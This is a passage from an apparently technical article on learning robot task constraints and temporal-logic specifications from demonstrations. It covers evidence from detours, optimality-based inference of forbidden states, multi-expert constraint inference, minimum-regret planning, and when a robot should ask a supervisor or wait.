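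The failures also left unnecessary goals in place, such as shooting down enemy fighters to limit friendly losses. A failed mission in which the fighters survive is consistent with that goal, so only a successful mission in which they survive can contradict it. Failures therefore help find missing requirements, but removing false ones takes successes that don't meet them. Showing the commander a simulated mission that turned back early with no losses would have tested whether these goals could be omitted. If the commander judged that it met the limit on losses, that one label would count against all the unnecessary goals at once.

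### Evidence from detours

When nobody is available to answer a query, the demonstrator's route can partly resolve the ambiguity, depending on how much shorter the avoided route would have been. Suppose the robot has only two routes to the recipient and chooses each with probability proportional to exp(−length), with length in metres. It takes a 12-metre route that avoids the storeroom.

| Length of the route through the storeroom | Chance of taking it if the task allows it | Odds in favour of a ban from one delivery that avoids it |
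|---|---|---|
| 8 metres | 98% | 56 to 1 |
| 16 metres | 2% | 1.02 to 1 |

It would take more than 220 deliveries of the second kind to match one detour of the first kind. This is the same maximum-entropy comparison, but with a cost-conscious demonstrator instead of a random agent.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a version that needs no probabilities. They take a demonstration that earns the highest reward the constraints permit and replace a few consecutive actions. They score the replacement by its reward during those steps plus the highest reward that a permitted continuation could still earn. If the replacement scores higher than the original actions, it must have broken a constraint. Otherwise, the replacement and its continuation would form a permitted run with more reward than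 the demonstration, which already has the highest permitted reward. The score includes the continuation because entering a dead end can gain reward for a few steps and lose it afterwards.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, applies reasoning from optimality to LTL formulas. Neider and Roy describe the technique as mixed-integer programming guided by counterexamples, and it uses only positive examples. If the demonstrator chose the best plan overall, a better run that a candidate formula allows is a counterexample to that formula. Suppose the robot goes ten metres out of its way to charge a battery that would have lasted anyway. The formula F delivered allows a shorter run without the detour, so the task must contain something more, perhaps F charged. A regularity that might have been a habit can therefore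 count as evidence of a goal if the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal.

Real demonstrators are rarely perfect, so the comparison needs a margin. If we assume a demonstrated 12-metre route is at most 25% longer than the best permitted one, any route shorter than 9.6 metres must break a rule, so the 8-metre shortcut still counts as evidence. If the margin is 50%, only routes shorter than 8 metres must break a rule, so the shortcut no longer counts.

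Zhang and colleagues use their argument as the basis of a method for finding forbidden states. From safe demonstrations, they learn a model of how actions change the state and an estimate of future reward. They then vary the demonstrated actions inside the model and keep the variations that appear to get more reward than the demonstrator did. They treat these as synthetic examples of unsafe behaviour, so no robot has to enter a dangerous state to produce them.

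In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also receives possibly unsafe runs, averaged 0.43. In five simulated locomotion tasks, controllers that used the new constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those based on ICSDICE, but still violated a constraint in about 3 to 74 steps of each 1,000-step episode. "Without unsafe data" describes only how the constraints were inferred, because Zhang and colleagues trained the locomotion controllers on a dataset that could contain violations.

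One shortcut in the method could make the constraints too broad. The proof guarantees that a better-scoring variation contains at least one violation, but training raises the average danger score across all of the variation's states. Harmless states on the way to a forbidden one may therefore also be scored as dangerous.

### When the assumed cost is wrong

All this depends on knowing what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. Suppose the storeroom is open to everyone, but it is noisy, and the courier would walk six extra metres to avoid it. The 8-metre shortcut is then equivalent to a 14-metre walk, so the courier would usually take the 12-metre route even without a ban, and each delivery by that route should favour a ban by only 1.14 to 1. A learner that counts distance alone still uses 56 to 1, and after five deliveries it is virtually certain of a ban that does not exist.

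Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of replacing the known reward with a learned one. One neural network learned to predict reward values, and another also learned to match how the true reward changes with small changes in state and action.

| Task | Violations with the known reward | With learned reward values | With learned values and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
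| Ant with joint limits | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

The figures are average violations per 1,000-step episode. Learning only the reward's values increased violations on all five tasks, and on two it made the method worse than ICSDICE (82.3 for the ant with joint limits and 83.0 for the half-cheetah). Matching the gradients helped, but it requires the true reward's gradients, which are unavailable when the reward is unknown.

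Another approach is to infer preferences and prohibitions together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that several kinds of expert share forbidden states but have different preferences. In their grid world, one kind of expert prefers grass, the other prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. The method divides the unlabelled runs between the two kinds, estimates what each prefers, and marks an unvisited state as forbidden if doing so makes the pooled runs sufficiently more probable.

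On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. In a separate test, the error was 0.0267 assuming one kind of expert and 0.0233 assuming two. So the improvement over the earlier methods may come more from estimating preferences at all than from telling the experts apart.

The method still banned several dry tiles that neither expert had visited. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues warn that if the threshold for adding a ban is too low, the method will forbid passable tiles that the experts merely disliked. The inferred preferences also gave water a negative value, so the model attributed the same avoidance to both dislike and a ban. More runs by the same experts cannot show how much of the avoidance is due to each, but the entry question can, provided the person answers whether a visit is acceptable and not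 whether they would choose to make one.

### Planning with several candidate formulas

A robot may have to act while its specification is still uncertain. *Planning with uncertain specifications* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) gives the planner a probability distribution over formulas and proposes four criteria for satisfying it. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* uses one of these, minimum regret, which scores a run by the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus the total probability of those it violates. If a run either satisfies or violates each formula, maximising this score is the same as maximising the probability that the run is acceptable.

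The planner uses formula progression to track what each candidate formula still requires. Its state combines the robot's physical situation with the remaining part of every formula, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the best policy. In the example with the bowl and plate, the robot places the plate first because that satisfies both formulas, even though there is a 70% chance that the plate is unnecessary.

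Extra work of this kind cannot reconcile F r with G ¬r. Suppose the recordings of the delivery robot were truncated, and four specifications remain:

| Specification | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver and never enter the storeroom | F delivered ∧ G ¬r | 0.40 |
| Deliver and visit the storeroom at some point | F delivered ∧ F r | 0.25 |
| Visit the storeroom before delivering | F delivered ∧ (¬delivered U r) | 0.20 |
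| Deliver | F delivered | 0.15 |

Visiting the storeroom and then delivering satisfies the last three formulas, so it is acceptable with probability 0.60. Delivering without a visit satisfies the first and last, with probability 0.55. To minimize regret, the robot should therefore visit the storeroom, even though the most probable formula forbids it. If the owner required a 90% chance of acceptability, no run would qualify.

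The published reward also mishandles goals that are still pending. A run receives a score only once every formula is satisfied, violated or reduced to a safety requirement. After a delivery without a visit, F r is none of these, so the run scores zero however long the robot stays out of the storeroom. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for the ban, 0.30 for a visit at any time and 0.25 for delivery alone. The planner chooses to enter the storeroom, because entering scores 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and staying out scores zero. Yet finishing without a visit would be acceptable with probability 0.70, compared with 0.55 for entering. The error arises because the planner assumes the run must continue when it could end. Adding a "stop" action that counts every pending goal as failed would correct the comparison.

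### When to ask or wait

Minimum regret also treats all violations as equally serious. For the four specifications in the table, suppose the penalty is 100 for breaking a ban, 20 for missing a required visit or making it too late, and 2 for asking a supervisor, who answers the omission question correctly.

| Plan | Probability that the run is acceptable | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visit, then deliver | 0.60 | 40 |
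| Deliver, then visit | 0.40 | 44 |
| Deliver without a visit | 0.55 | 9 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1.00 | 2 |
| Deliver, ask, then visit if necessary | 0.80 | 6 |

With these penalties, the robot should stay out of the storeroom if it cannot ask, although visiting first is slightly more likely to be acceptable. Asking is better than either. If the supervisor says that a finished run needs no visit, the robot delivers and stops; otherwise it visits the storeroom first, which satisfies both versions of the goal. One answer is enough to act correctly, even though learning that no visit is needed does not show whether the storeroom is forbidden or irrelevant.

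Asking is worthwhile for a single delivery if it costs less than 9. If the supervisor is wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost of mistakes is 2.45, so the limit falls to 6.55. An answer can also apply to later deliveries. A question that costs 50 is not worth asking for one delivery, but it is for six, since staying out without asking costs 9 each time, or 54 in total.

If the robot delivers before it asks, it can no longer satisfy the formula that requires an earlier visit. Standing still keeps all four formulas satisfiable. Suppose waiting ten minutes incurs a loss of 1, and there is a 90% chance a supervisor will come by in that time and answer at no further loss. The expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, slightly less than for calling someone straight away. If nobody is likely to come, waiting only adds 1 to the 9 that the robot can expect to lose anyway.

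Waiting is also risky when the task may have a deadline. If one candidate formula requires delivery within 20 steps, standing at the door for 30 steps violates it, just as entering the storeroom violates the ban. The planner can account for this only if its candidates include formulas with deadlines, and truncated recordings in which the robot never delayed give little evidence of how long it may wait.
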